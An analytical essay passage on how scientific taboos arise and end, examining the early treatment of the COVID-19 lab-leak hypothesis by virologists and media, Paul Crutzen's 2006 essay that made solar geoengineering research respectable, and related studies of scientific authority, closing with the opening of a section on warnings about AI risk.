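In 2020 many scientists avoided or condemned the hypothesis that the COVID-19 pandemic began with an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors found the first patients. The hypothesis explained a past event and, unlike a bomb measurement or a plan to cool the planet, gave nobody a new way to do harm. But it had implications for the safety of virology, because if it was true, research in the field had caused millions of deaths and could do so again.

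People used "lab leak" for several possible accidents. Researchers might have caught a natural virus from a bat sample they had collected, or SARS-CoV-2 might have escaped after they engineered it or changed it by growing it repeatedly in cells or animals. In early 2020, a separate claim that China had built the virus as a weapon was also spreading online, and people who rejected that claim often wrote as if they had ruled out an accident too. The rival explanation is that the virus passed from bats to people without any laboratory involvement, probably through wild mammals sold at a market.

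### What the virologists told each other

On 31 January 2020 Kristian Andersen, who studies the evolution of viruses at Scripps Research, warned Anthony Fauci, the head of the US government's infectious disease research institute, that he and several colleagues "all find the genome inconsistent with expectations from evolutionary theory", as The Intercept (2022) reported. He added that their opinions could change. One feature that troubled them was the furin cleavage site, a short insertion in the spike protein that helps the virus enter human cells. None of the virus's closest known relatives has one at that spot.

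Fauci and about a dozen scientists discussed the problem by phone the next day. *Paul Distorts Fauci's Diary Entry About COVID-19 and Wet Market* (FactCheck.org, 2026) compares two accounts of the call in Fauci's diary. In his entry for that day, Fauci wrote that two participants were convinced of a natural origin and that the rest thought deliberate insertion possible. Gounder, in *What Fauci's diary says about COVID's origins, schools, and boosters*, identifies the two as Christian Drosten, a German virologist, and Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu experiments had caused the dispute of 2011. In an entry from June 2021, Fauci recalled an even split. Neither entry shows that most of the group believed the virus was engineered, since a scientist can think a possibility worth investigating without thinking it likely.

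Four people from these discussions, Andersen, Edward Holmes, Robert Garry and Andrew Rambaut, began drafting a paper with a fifth virologist, Ian Lipkin. In early February, Andersen told the others that an escape from the Wuhan laboratory was "so friggin' likely" because it was already doing this type of work. Rambaut predicted a disaster if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested saying that they could not distinguish natural evolution from an escape, and so were content to attribute the virus to natural processes. Andersen agreed, and said he hated it when politics entered science but that it was unavoidable here. House Republicans accidentally released messages from this exchange in July 2023, according to The Intercept (2023).

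On 8 February Andersen wrote that the group had been trying to "disprove any type of lab theory", but that the evidence did not justify high confidence in any explanation. Critics read this as an admission that the authors had chosen their conclusion in advance. Trying to disprove a hypothesis is also an ordinary way to test it, and Andersen went on to say, in effect, that the attempt had failed so far.

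### The Lancet statement

On 19 February, while the paper was under review, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* supporting their Chinese colleagues and saying they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They cited genome studies that pointed to wildlife, but these could not rule out every kind of accident, because a bat virus that infected a laboratory worker would also have come from wildlife.

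Peter Daszak, who had organized the statement, ran EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that had passed US government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. The campaigning newsroom U.S. Right to Know obtained his emails, which show that he wanted "to avoid the appearance of a political statement". According to its article *EcoHealth Alliance orchestrated key scientists’ statement on “natural origin” of SARS-CoV-2*, one signatory, Linda Saif, asked whether to add a sentence or two of evidence against a laboratory virus, but the published letter contained no such argument.

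Daszak also suggested to Ralph Baric that neither of them sign, to put some distance between themselves and the statement. Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, had worked with the Wuhan institute. He stayed off the list, but Daszak signed. The statement by Calisher, Carroll and colleagues nevertheless ended, "We declare no competing interests."

Sixteen months later, *The Lancet* added a disclosure of Daszak's work with the institute and recused him from its own inquiry into the virus's origins, as Times Higher Education's *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter* (2021) reported. In July 2021, 24 of the 27 signatories signed a new letter that still favoured a natural origin but used softer language, as Washington Examiner's *Daszak and scientists stand by Lancet letter condemning Wuhan lab ‘conspiracy theories’* (2021) noted.

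### "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2"

The virologists' paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 17 March 2020, a month after they had posted a draft online. It made four main arguments:

- The spike protein grips human cells well, but not in the way that computer models would have recommended to a designer.
- The rest of the genome does not match any virus that laboratories were known to use as a starting point.
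- A coronavirus found in pangolins grips cells with a nearly identical region, so nature can produce one.
- Furin cleavage sites occur in other coronaviruses, and growing a virus in cells was unlikely to produce the features found around this one.

These are reasonable arguments against the idea that a scientist made the virus by following published predictions and using a published virus. They are weaker if the scientist used an unpublished virus, and they barely address the possibility that somebody caught an unmodified virus from a sample. According to a summary of Baric's testimony from Sen. Rand Paul's office (2026), Baric had found years earlier that a virus that grips too tightly spreads less well. If the summary is accurate, the first argument is also weaker, because a knowledgeable designer might have avoided the supposedly ideal grip. Paul, a Kentucky Republican who leads a Senate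 investigation into the pandemic's origin, believes the virus probably came from a laboratory.

The paper conceded that nobody could yet prove or disprove the other theories of the virus's origin, but it also said, "We do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible." Less than four weeks earlier, one day after the *Lancet* statement, Andersen had told an editor at *Nature* that the pangolin viruses did not help to refute a laboratory origin. He wrote that a laboratory origin had to be treated as a serious scientific theory and not dismissed as a conspiracy theory.

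Andersen says the group changed its mind because of the evidence. In 2021 he wrote that it had seriously considered a leak, and that new data, analysis and discussion had led to its conclusions. He told Congress under oath that by the paper's final version he no longer thought it plausible that the virus had developed in laboratory cultures (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, *Investigating the Proximal Origin of a Cover-Up*, 2023). The pangolin virus supports part of this account, because it showed that a feature that had looked designed existed in nature. But Andersen already knew about that virus when he wrote to *Nature*, so it cannot explain why the paper's conclusions then became so firm.

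His doubts also returned after publication. Pielke's *We Just Need to Re-Convince Ourselves It's Coincidence* includes messages from June 2020 in which Andersen wrote that the authors could not rule out that somebody had inserted the furin site, and that he had "less confidence" in the paper's strong conclusion. He put the odds at 70 to 30 against a laboratory origin. Holmes put them at 80 to 20 against, and later at 90 to 10.

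Paul announced the release in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Slack Messages Reveal Proximal Origin Authors Privately Doubted the Science*, which presents these figures as proof that the authors doubted their own paper. The authors were less certain than the paper suggested, but the figures also count against the accusation that they secretly believed in a leak. They thought a natural origin considerably more likely, but had published as if it were the only plausible one. If social pressure caused this, it is a mild case of preference falsification.

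The authors revisited the question in September 2021, when journalists and amateur investigators published a leaked grant proposal called DEFUSE. In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, with Baric and the Wuhan institute as partners, had asked a US defence research agency to fund a project that included inserting furin cleavage sites into bat coronaviruses, and the agency had refused. Rambaut wrote that it was not implausible that somebody had tried some of this anyway, and that "we just need to re-convince ourselves it is coincidence". He also advised the others to stay off email, apparently because of public-records requests. Pielke, a science policy scholar and a critic of the paper, concludes that they were not following the evidence wherever it led. Rambaut's advice about email is hard to defend, but the authors also discussed which genetic sequences a laboratory would have chosen and how it could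 have inserted them, which suggests that they were still testing the possibility of a laboratory origin in private.

### How the news media and platforms treated it

Few readers of *Nature Medicine* could judge the virology, so the paper's conclusion spread more widely than its argument. Readers had opened the paper about three million times within weeks, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Visual timeline*. On 17 April 2020 Fauci cited it from the White House podium. As The Nation points out, he did not mention that it had grown out of confidential discussions he had taken part in.

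Journalists had begun to dismiss the subject before the paper appeared. In February Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, said there was no evidence that the outbreak had started in a Wuhan laboratory but that people should ask whether it had. The *Washington Post* said in a headline that he was repeating an already debunked conspiracy theory. Richard Ebright, one of the scientists it quoted, had rejected the idea that the virus was engineered or a bioweapon but thought an ordinary laboratory accident was possible. The newspaper corrected the article in May 2021.

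In February 2020, Facebook attached a "false information" label to a *New York Post* opinion piece about a possible laboratory leak, and it removed the label in April. In February 2021, the company began removing posts that said the virus was man-made, and it stopped in May. This policy did not cover the claim that a natural virus had escaped, but users could hardly be sure how moderators would apply it.

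The public still heard about the hypothesis. President Donald Trump said on 30 April 2020 that he had seen evidence for it, and conservative media discussed it constantly. The silence was mainly among scientists and in the newsrooms that relied on them.

### Why scientists kept away from it

Association with Trump explains much of the silence after April 2020 but not how it began, because in January and February Trump was still praising China's response. The early messages express a different political fear, about what would follow if Western scientists accused China. Several signatories of the *Lancet* statement had worked with Chinese researchers for years and saw them being accused in rumours while they were fighting an epidemic. Anti-Asian harassment grew as the virus spread, and Trump's phrase "the China virus" made an accusation against a Chinese laboratory look like part of the same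 campaign. This was a good reason to choose words carefully, but it had no bearing on where the virus came from.

Conflicts of interest are best documented in Daszak's case, because the statement he organized protected research that his organization had funded. The evidence against Andersen is weaker. He and his colleagues were awaiting an $8.9 million grant from Fauci's institute, and The Intercept reports that he feared being branded a "crackpot" for looking into a leak. But independent reviewers had scored the application in November 2019, before the virus was known. Andersen called the idea that the grant was a reward "absurd and false", according to National Review. He also denied that Fauci had prompted the paper. But in an email of 12 February 2020, he had told a *Nature* editor that Fauci and others had "prompted" the work, according to The Nation's *A House Subcommittee Releases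 Key Documents on the Pandemic Origin Paper*. Such prompting would not mean that Fauci dictated the paper's conclusion, but readers should have been told about it.

Some scientists said they feared for their field. The day after the call, Fouchier warned the others that more debate about such accusations would distract researchers and do "unnecessary harm to science in general and science in China in particular". Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), worried about harm to "science and international harmony". In May 2020 Holmes remarked that the paper had done Baric a "MASSIVE favour", since Baric's work would otherwise have been "in the cross-hairs". The remark shows that the authors understood that their conclusion helped colleagues, but it does not prove a motive, because Holmes was describing an effect he had noticed about six weeks after publication.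 The scientists' fears were realistic. In April 2020 the NIH cancelled EcoHealth's grant under political pressure, and suspicion of a leak later contributed to tighter rules on gain-of-function research.

Most virologists would have favoured a natural origin on scientific grounds even without these pressures. The first SARS virus had reached people through traded wild animals in 2002, and no one had shown that the Wuhan institute possessed SARS-CoV-2 or anything close enough to become it. The private odds of June 2020 suggest that this judgment was sincere. But it cannot explain the gap between a 20 or 30 percent chance and "not plausible", or the decision to call a question about laboratory safety a conspiracy theory. Political fear and loyalty to colleagues explain those better.

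### The letter of May 2021

On 14 May 2021 *Science* published "Investigate the origins of COVID-19", a letter in which 18 researchers said that an accidental release and a natural spillover "both remain viable" and asked for a proper investigation of each. They were responding to a joint study by Chinese scientists and a team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO). In March the study had called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", and the researchers objected that only 4 of its 313 pages dealt with that possibility. WHO's own director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had already said that it needed more investigation.

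The letter worked partly because of who signed it. Jesse Bloom and David Relman, two of its organizers, were respected researchers on viruses and microbes. Baric signed, although he had more reason than most to want the question closed. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who later became the leading advocate of the market origin, signed too. The signatories did not say a leak was likely. They praised the Chinese doctors, scientists and journalists who had shared information early on, which made it harder to mistake the letter for an attack on China.

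Alina Chan, a molecular biologist who signed, had argued since May 2020 that scientists should consider a laboratory origin. She told NBC News that for others it had been "scarier to be associated with Trump and to become a tool for racists". By May 2021 Trump was out of office. Cautious scientists could also now criticize the joint study as a poor investigation without accusing anyone of causing a pandemic.

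Little new evidence about the laboratory itself had come out in the meantime, which suggests that many scientists had been holding back. But the letter was only one cause of the change. Long articles making the case for a leak had appeared that spring, and on 23 May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that three workers at the Wuhan institute had fallen ill in November 2019. On 26 May President Joe Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to review the question, and Facebook dropped its ban the same day.

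### Where the evidence stands in late 2026

The best evidence for a natural origin comes from the Huanan market in Wuhan. Two 2022 studies in *Science* mapped the earliest known cases and found them clustered around the market, including cases in patients with no known connection to it. Worobey, who worked on both studies, put the chance of a coincidence at "1 in 10,000", according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). Traces of the virus in samples from the market were concentrated where traders had sold live mammals that can catch it, and a 2024 study in *Cell* found some of those traces mixed with the animals' genetic material. Two early lineages of the virus were present at the market, which proponents of a natural origin take as a sign that it jumped from animals to people at least twice.

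Critics question each step. Chinese doctors initially looked for cases among people linked to the market, so they may have missed others. Worobey replies that this bias would not explain why patients without a link lived so close to the market. Investigators took the samples after the virus had been spreading among people for weeks, so infected shoppers could have left the traces. When Bloom reanalysed the samples in 2023, he found that those with more material from raccoon dogs, a leading suspected source, did not tend to contain more viral material. The two lineages differ by only two mutations, and one may have evolved from the other in people. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, which authorities cleared before anyone could test the live mammals.

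The case for a laboratory origin begins with location. Wuhan had one of the world's leading centres for research on SARS-like bat viruses, while the bats that carry the closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 live far to the south. The institute worked on some of these viruses under modest safety precautions. The DEFUSE proposal shows that its partners had considered inserting a furin site before a virus with one appeared in the same city. Holmes privately called this coincidence "very striking". China has also withheld the records that could clear the institute.

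Defenders of the market origin answer that the opportunity for an accident is not evidence that one happened. No known virus from the institute could have become SARS-CoV-2, and there is no evidence that anyone carried out the DEFUSE work. The distance from the bats proves little, because Jonathan Pekar and colleagues argue in a 2025 study, reported by Ara, that traders carried infected animals hundreds of miles to city markets before both SARS outbreaks. In *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*, Rasmussen concedes that nobody can prove a leak did not happen but thinks all the evidence fits a market origin.

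WHO's advisory group on new pathogens reported in June 2025 that natural spillover was the best-supported hypothesis, but that the origin could not be settled without more data. China had not supplied hundreds of early genetic sequences that WHO requested, or details of the work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories. The group's chair said that deliberate manipulation was "largely unsupported" by other reports, according to Health Policy Watch. Four of the 27 members did not put their names to the report. The other 23 restated its conclusions in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature* in February 2026.

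Virologists agree more about the origin of COVID-19 than intelligence agencies do. In a 2024 survey of 168 experts by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, respondents gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 percent and a research accident 21 percent. By January 2025, the CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favouring a laboratory origin, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural one, according to a US intelligence memo from that month described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. The CIA had low confidence in its judgment, and news reports said the change was not based on new intelligence. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory origin at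 80 to 95 percent in 2020, but the service has not published its evidence.

The documents released in the United States in 2026 reveal more about how officials handled the question than about the virus. In May 2020, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave equal weight to the escape of a modified virus, the escape of a natural virus and a natural spillover. Their report found that the Wuhan institute had everything needed for an accident, but did not conclude that one had happened. The director of national intelligence published the report in June 2026 in a release titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which accused Fauci of manipulating intelligence. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reported that the documents show much less than this. James Erdman, a CIA officer, had testified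 that May that managers repeatedly altered analysts' findings that favoured a leak, though he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. The Washington Examiner's *CIA whistleblower accuses Fauci of misleading intelligence community on COVID-19 origins* reported that the CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater" but repeated that a leak was most likely.

According to Sen. Rand Paul's office (2026), Fauci refused to answer questions at a Senate hearing in July 2026, and Paul's committee voted in August to hold him in contempt. In November, a retired CIA officer was still disputing the government's claim that it could release no more records (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

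On the published evidence, the market is the more likely origin. Supporters of a market origin can point to patients and traces of virus in a particular place, while the case for a laboratory still rests mostly on opportunity and suspicious behaviour. But evidence of a laboratory accident would mainly be in records that China controls, so the lack of direct evidence counts less against the laboratory hypothesis.

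### Whether it got a fair hearing

The laboratory-origin hypothesis could be false and still have been treated unfairly, but those who defend scientists' conduct in 2020 say that experts considered a leak earlier and more seriously than anyone else and rejected it for scientific reasons. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at Dartmouth College, makes this argument in Michigan Public's *Rand Paul releases Anthony Fauci's pandemic-era diary notes* (2026), saying that scientists have to draw conclusions from the data they have and then revise them. Scientists also don't owe every idea equal time, especially when its loudest supporters are blaming a foreign country without evidence. Four scientists who co-wrote the *Nature Medicine* paper go further in the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), complaining that false balance in the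 press has encouraged conspiracy theories.

The critics' best answer is that the serious consideration took place in private. The public never heard that the experts' estimates ran as high as 30 percent, or that the organizer of the *Lancet* statement had a stake in the matter. When outside scientists raised technical objections to the paper in May 2020, Andersen dismissed them in messages to his co-authors, but within weeks he was worrying about the furin site himself. Pielke argues that this made a high-level investigation less likely. His claim is hard to establish, because American intelligence analysts were examining a possible leak by March 2020 regardless of what virologists published, and China could have refused access to any inquiry.

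The critics are right that the laboratory-origin hypothesis did not get a fair hearing, even though the virologists were probably right that the virus had a natural origin. Scientists who thought a natural origin more likely could have said so, given rough odds and asked for the laboratory's records, much as the *Science* letter did a year later. Instead, colleagues who wanted to ask about an accident risked being grouped with conspiracy theorists. Some of that stigma outlasted 2021. Borel and Rothschild (2024) began a podcast episode on whether a leak was likely by predicting that some people would say they should not be doing the episode at all.

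## Senior scientists who make a subject respectable

Many climate scientists credit Paul Crutzen's 2006 essay on cooling the Earth with making the idea respectable, though it was already decades old and scholars disagree about how much of the change was his doing. He wrote the essay alone, whereas the letter that reopened the question of COVID-19's origin had 18 signatories. In the threshold model of how silences end, a legitimizer counts as more than one speaker, and Crutzen's case suggests what gives a legitimizer that extra influence.

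### The argument of the essay

Crutzen's argument in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* started with air pollution. Burning fossil fuels releases sulphur dioxide, about half of which turns into fine particles. He cited a World Health Organization estimate that pollution particles cause more than 500,000 premature deaths a year. But the particles also reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, and Crutzen thought they might be cancelling between 25 and 65 percent of greenhouse warming. Cleaning the air therefore saves lives but removes some of this cooling. One model study he cited found that cleaning the air completely could warm most continents by 0.8 °C and the Arctic by 4 °C.

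Mark Lawrence is an atmospheric scientist who began as Crutzen's student and worked with him for nearly 30 years. In *Remembering Paul Crutzen* (2021), he writes that Crutzen had already heard policymakers repeatedly use the excuse that they could not cut sulphur pollution because doing so would reveal more of the warming.

Crutzen proposed replacing the haze with a much smaller amount of sulphur in the stratosphere, where particles last far longer than the week or so they survive near the ground. He put the warming from removing the haze at 1.4 watts per square metre. To estimate how much sulphur would offset it, he used the Pinatubo eruption, whose particles produced 4.5 watts of cooling. He divided this by the 6 million tonnes of sulphur still aloft six months after the eruption, which gave 0.75 watts per million tonnes. Offsetting 1.4 watts would therefore take about 1.9 million tonnes.

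Because the sulphur particles fall out of the stratosphere, somebody would have to add about 1 million tonnes of sulphur a year if they lasted two years, or about 2 million if they lasted one. Crutzen estimated that this would cost $25–50 billion a year, using a price of $25 billion per million tonnes based on the National Academies' 1992 report. He compared this with the world's military spending of nearly $1,000 billion. The added sulphur would amount to only 2–4 percent of what people were already releasing lower in the atmosphere.

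Crutzen's calculation is rough. He assumed, based on one eruption, that the cooling rises in proportion to the sulphur, and he called the 1.4 watts uncertain. Other researchers thought the haze might be offsetting much more warming than that, in which case the scheme would need more sulphur. But a rough estimate was enough to show that the idea deserved research, which is what he was asking for.

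Starting from air pollution also made the proposal look less like a new interference with nature, since pollution was already cooling the planet by accident and killing people. Readers soon lost sight of this, and Lawrence notes that other arguments replaced the dilemma that had bothered Crutzen. Two years later, *Why research on geoengineering?* (Schmidt, Aaheim and colleagues, 2008) cited the essay without mentioning air pollution and treated geoengineering as something to have ready if emission cuts failed. Crutzen had made that argument too, but he had started from air pollution.

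### The backlash and the commentaries

A draft of the essay provoked what Lawrence calls a "tremendous backlash" from colleagues, who feared that discussing the idea would distract from cutting carbon dioxide. Crutzen shared the worry, but he also thought that the focus on carbon dioxide was getting in the way of removing pollution that was already killing people. He revised the essay extensively over many rounds with Lawrence and several others, and then published it.

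The published version contains many reservations. Crutzen called cutting emissions by far the preferred solution and wrote that nobody should use his idea to justify inadequate climate policies. He reminded readers that the ozone hole had taken scientists by surprise. He asked for computer modelling first, and for small tests in the atmosphere only if the results justified them. Lawrence does not say which of these passages Crutzen added to satisfy his critics.

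Ralph Cicerone, an atmospheric chemist who was then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in a commentary printed beside the essay that some people had opposed its publication even after peer review and revision, for sincere reasons that were not wholly scientific. Their opposition is some of the best evidence that geoengineering was taboo, because lack of interest cannot explain an attempt to block a paper that has passed review.

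Cicerone supported research but wanted to keep it separate from deployment. Scientists would hold off on large interventions while they studied the idea and published their findings, so that others could expose bad schemes. He knew from experience that this could work. In 1991 he and two colleagues had proposed protecting the ozone layer by injecting hydrocarbons over Antarctica, and by 1994 they had found that a chemical reaction missing from their first model undermined the plan. In a later talk, described in *feb 15 2011 geoengineering research* (2011), he compared his approach to the biologists' voluntary halt of the 1970s.

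In his commentary, subtitled "to speak or not to speak", Lawrence argued for speaking. In a passage that Schmidt and colleagues quote, he warned that without careful research now, scientists would be unprepared to advise politicians about the risks later. Lawrence had helped revise the essay, so he was not an independent judge of it.

MacCracken (2006), in *Geoengineering*, raised the most detailed objections. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that offsetting one year's emissions would require roughly 200 years of injections. The particles would also scatter sunlight, which would reduce output from solar power plants that depend on the direct beam. After the eruption of El Chichón in 1982, total sunlight at one such plant in California fell by about 2 percent, but the direct beam fell by about 25 percent. A 1978 treaty against hostile changes to the weather might also make the scheme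 illegal. But MacCracken too concluded that research would be prudent.

Gavin Schmidt, the NASA climate modeller who wrote the RealClimate post about the essay, explained that the journal added commentaries because people who oppose emission cuts often seize on such ideas. The commentaries also turned general disapproval into specific claims about scattered light or the length of the commitment, which researchers could check.

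### What gave Crutzen his influence

The communications scholar Declan Fahy told SRM360 that the essay mattered mainly because Crutzen had written it. Crutzen had at least four advantages.

Crutzen had standing in the right field. Damage to the ozone layer is the most obvious danger of putting sulphur in the stratosphere, and he had shared a Nobel Prize for explaining how ozone forms and breaks down. When he estimated that the ozone loss would be smaller than after the Pinatubo eruption, few people could credibly call him naive. Fahy (2023), in *The Laureate as Public Intellectual*, adds that Crutzen was never a celebrity. He wrote for scientists and policymakers, in journals read across many disciplines.

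His record of caution also made it hard for colleagues to dismiss him as an enthusiast for large-scale technology. In the 1970s he had opposed supersonic airliners because their exhaust would damage the ozone layer. In the 1980s he had helped start the debate on "nuclear winter", the idea that smoke from burning cities would darken and chill the Earth. Time wrote in 2007 that he had not shied away from annoying industry or governments.

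Crutzen had little to gain, since he was 72 and had stepped down as a director of his institute six years earlier. He told Stafford (2006), in *Should we flood the air with sulfur?*, that the idea would need 20 years of intensive research and that "this will not happen in my lifetime".

Finally, he expected to make enemies by speaking out, and the reaction to his draft had shown that he would. He said that he had doubted such schemes until two years before and that "desperation" at the lack of political action had driven him to consider them. Listeners tend to discount a statement that the speaker would have made anyway, so they have more reason to take notice of one that strains friendships and goes against a lifetime of warnings about interfering with the atmosphere.

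Crutzen's essay could influence even people who disagreed with him. Gavin Schmidt doubted that anyone could ever work out the details, and thought people should simply stop disturbing the climate. But he told Stafford that Crutzen's involvement gave the idea legitimacy, and he read the essay as a request to look at the idea more seriously.

Crutzen's reputation was not enough on its own, however. In a 2002 *Nature* article about the Anthropocene, his name for an age in which people dominate the planet, he had already suggested that large-scale climate engineering might be necessary. He already had his Nobel Prize, and *Nature* was more famous than the journal he used in 2006, but the suggestion drew no comparable reaction. It was a passing remark, with no figures to dispute. The politics had also changed by 2006, when it was clearer that the Kyoto Protocol was not bringing emissions under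 control.

### Messengers who had less effect

Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb physicist, promoted a similar idea in 1997, and climate scientists mostly ignored it. Teller was at least as famous as Crutzen, and his version addressed a real flaw. According to MacCracken, Teller and his colleagues suggested tiny reflectors that would send sunlight back towards its source instead of scattering it across the sky. The quality of the proposal therefore does not explain why it did so much worse than Crutzen's.

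Gavin Schmidt attributed the poor reception of Teller's proposal to Teller himself. Teller had become estranged from other scientists, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who had worked with him, once joked that Teller's enthusiasm for an idea might be a sign that it would not work. Teller had promoted huge technical projects for most of his career, so he risked nothing by promoting another. In 2002 he and two colleagues wrote that their case held whether or not the reader believed that people were warming the planet. Crutzen, by contrast, was so worried about warming that he was willing to consider a remedy he disliked. But Teller's timing was also worse, because in 1997 governments were about to sign the Kyoto Protocol and a fallback seemed less necessary.

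The cosmologist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The warning was reported worldwide, but AI researchers could reply that he had never built a system that learns. Fahy uses Hawking as an example of a celebrity scientist, someone the media treat as the face of science as a whole. That kind of fame gives a scientist a public audience but little authority among specialists in another subject.

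Stuart Russell was criticizing his own field and had nearly the same credentials as Crutzen, but he lacked standing with the deep learning researchers who dismissed him as old-fashioned. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, got a much wider hearing in 2023, though by then they could also point to ChatGPT.

Standing therefore seems to matter most, and it is much narrower than fame. This conclusion rests on a handful of cases whose outcomes are already known, and in each of them the messenger and the timing changed together. A scientist with the standing to make a subject respectable may also be wrong about it. The dispute over Crutzen's draft was mostly about how politicians would react to it. His Nobel Prize in chemistry didn't qualify him to judge that, and his critics, who were mostly climate scientists, were no better qualified.

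### Was Crutzen a cause or a figurehead?

Ina Möller, writing for SRM360, thinks Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, gets too much credit for starting geoengineering research. She cites the historian James Fleming, who found that interest in geoengineering was already growing in 2003 and 2004. Around then, the US National Research Council, Britain's Tyndall Centre for climate research and the US Defense Department all organized workshops or reports. In 2006 NASA and the Carnegie Institution invited Fleming to a conference on "managing solar radiation". Möller argues that activity inside these powerful organizations probably did at least as much as Crutzen's short essay to get research going. Crutzen's prestige then made him the "ideal figurehead" to justify and explain the growth that followed.

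MacCracken describes an even earlier attempt. When President George W. Bush's administration first drew up its climate technology programme in 2001, it included geoengineering, and officials held a meeting that autumn and prepared a draft report. Somebody pointed out that if geoengineering was cheap and workable, there would be an economic case for giving up on emission cuts. That would have added to the impression that the administration was not serious about them. Supporters then presented geoengineering instead as a last resort against unexpectedly fast or damaging warming. Crutzen made much the same case in public five years later.

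So Crutzen did not invent the argument, and some officials were ready to listen before he published his essay. But the workshops are weaker evidence against his influence than they first appear. The NASA conference took place on 18 and 19 November 2006, three months after the essay came out (Lane, Caldeira and colleagues, 2007, *Workshop Report on Managing Solar Radiation*). The organizers may have had the idea earlier, but those who attended had time to read the essay first.

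The earlier meetings had not made the subject respectable among scientists either. In a June 2006 article excerpted in Energy Bulletin's *Environment* (2006), the *New York Times* reporter William Broad wrote that few journals would publish geoengineering proposals and few government agencies would pay for feasibility studies. Officials could discuss geoengineering in a closed meeting without changing what a young climate modeller thought was safe to submit. Govindasamy Bala, one such modeller, remembers Crutzen's essay as an abrupt change. Even Clive Hamilton, a prominent opponent of geoengineering, treats it as a turning point. In the EuTRACE Journal (2013) he wrote that almost all climate scientists had disapproved of the research for years, and that Crutzen's critics "lost the argument".

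Research would probably have grown without Crutzen, but later and more slowly, and perhaps with people like Teller as its best-known advocates. Müller (2025), in *Paul J. Crutzen*, makes the suitably modest claim that Crutzen started the "resumption" of a discussion.

Other people also had to keep the discussion going. For her 2019 thesis, Möller mapped everyone who had spoken at two or more of 74 geoengineering events from 2006 to 2018. In the early years the network had 94 members, and two of them stood out as links between groups that otherwise had little contact. David Keith, who had been publishing on the subject since 1992, connected American and British researchers with those in continental Europe. Andy Parker, a policy expert, did the same and also brought in people from developing countries. Several of the scientists and officials Möller interviewed had first heard of geoengineering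 in a talk by Keith or Parker. Her data begin in 2006, so they cannot show who started the revival, but they suggest that after Crutzen made the subject easier to discuss, others drew people into the discussion.

### Möller's four-step pattern

Möller found the same sequence at several stages of geoengineering's rise:

1. Somebody introduces the idea to a new audience.
2. The audience argues about it heatedly.
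3. A person or body with authority intervenes.
4. The debate falls into line with that authority's judgment.

The sequence then starts again with another audience. She compares the process to a fractal, a shape whose parts resemble the whole, because it can occur within a small group of researchers, a national government or an international organization. If one step fails, the idea may get no further. Teller introduced his version to climate scientists, for example, but nobody they trusted took it up.

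Crutzen fits the third step in the debate among climate scientists. For the wider research world, Möller gives that role to official assessments, above all the Royal Society's 2009 report. She and Aarti Gupta argue that such reports shape research without setting rules, because scientists and funders adopt their categories. One researcher told Möller that she had wanted to study carbon dioxide removal, but "no-one was funding it". The Royal Society had singled out stratospheric particles as a major area of interest, so the researcher joined a project focused on them.

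The fourth step can silence a different group of people. People who questioned whether geoengineering research was worthwhile described its conferences as hostile, and some left the field. Möller herself saw moderators ignore fundamental criticism or cut it short. These accounts come from a small number of interviews and three large conferences, and researchers in any field get tired of being told that it should not exist. But supporters of geoengineering remember similar treatment before 2006.

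Möller derived the pattern from one case, and it is loose enough to fit many other cases after the fact. It does not predict who will count as an authority or whether they will encourage discussion or discourage it. An eminent scientist could just as easily end the discussion at the third stage.

### How eminent scientists keep subjects closed

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the small fields of 452 leading US life scientists who had died while still active in research with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. Because the timing of such deaths is more or less random, the comparison is close to an experiment.

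After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 percent more than they otherwise would have. Many of them were newcomers. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The stars had apparently been keeping out good work.

Few of the stars were editing major journals or sitting on grant panels when they died, so most of them could not have been blocking rivals directly. Azoulay and his colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a star in the star's own field. Outsiders were also less likely to enter a field where the star's collaborators formed a close group or controlled money and journals. Many scientists obey a taboo in a similar way, expecting a bad reception and working on something else.

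The study measured competition between approaches in biomedicine, where nobody had declared the newcomers' questions improper, so it is only indirect evidence about taboos. The death of a star scientist also raised outsiders' output by only a modest amount, less than a tenth, whereas papers on reflecting sunlight multiplied within a few years of Crutzen's essay. One eminent scientist's presence may deter newcomers much less than the disapproval of a whole field.

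## When events end the silence: AI risk from 2022 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had a standing in deep learning comparable to Paul Crutzen's in atmospheric chemistry. Both began warning of catastrophe in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is hard to separate the effect of their warnings from that of the technology.

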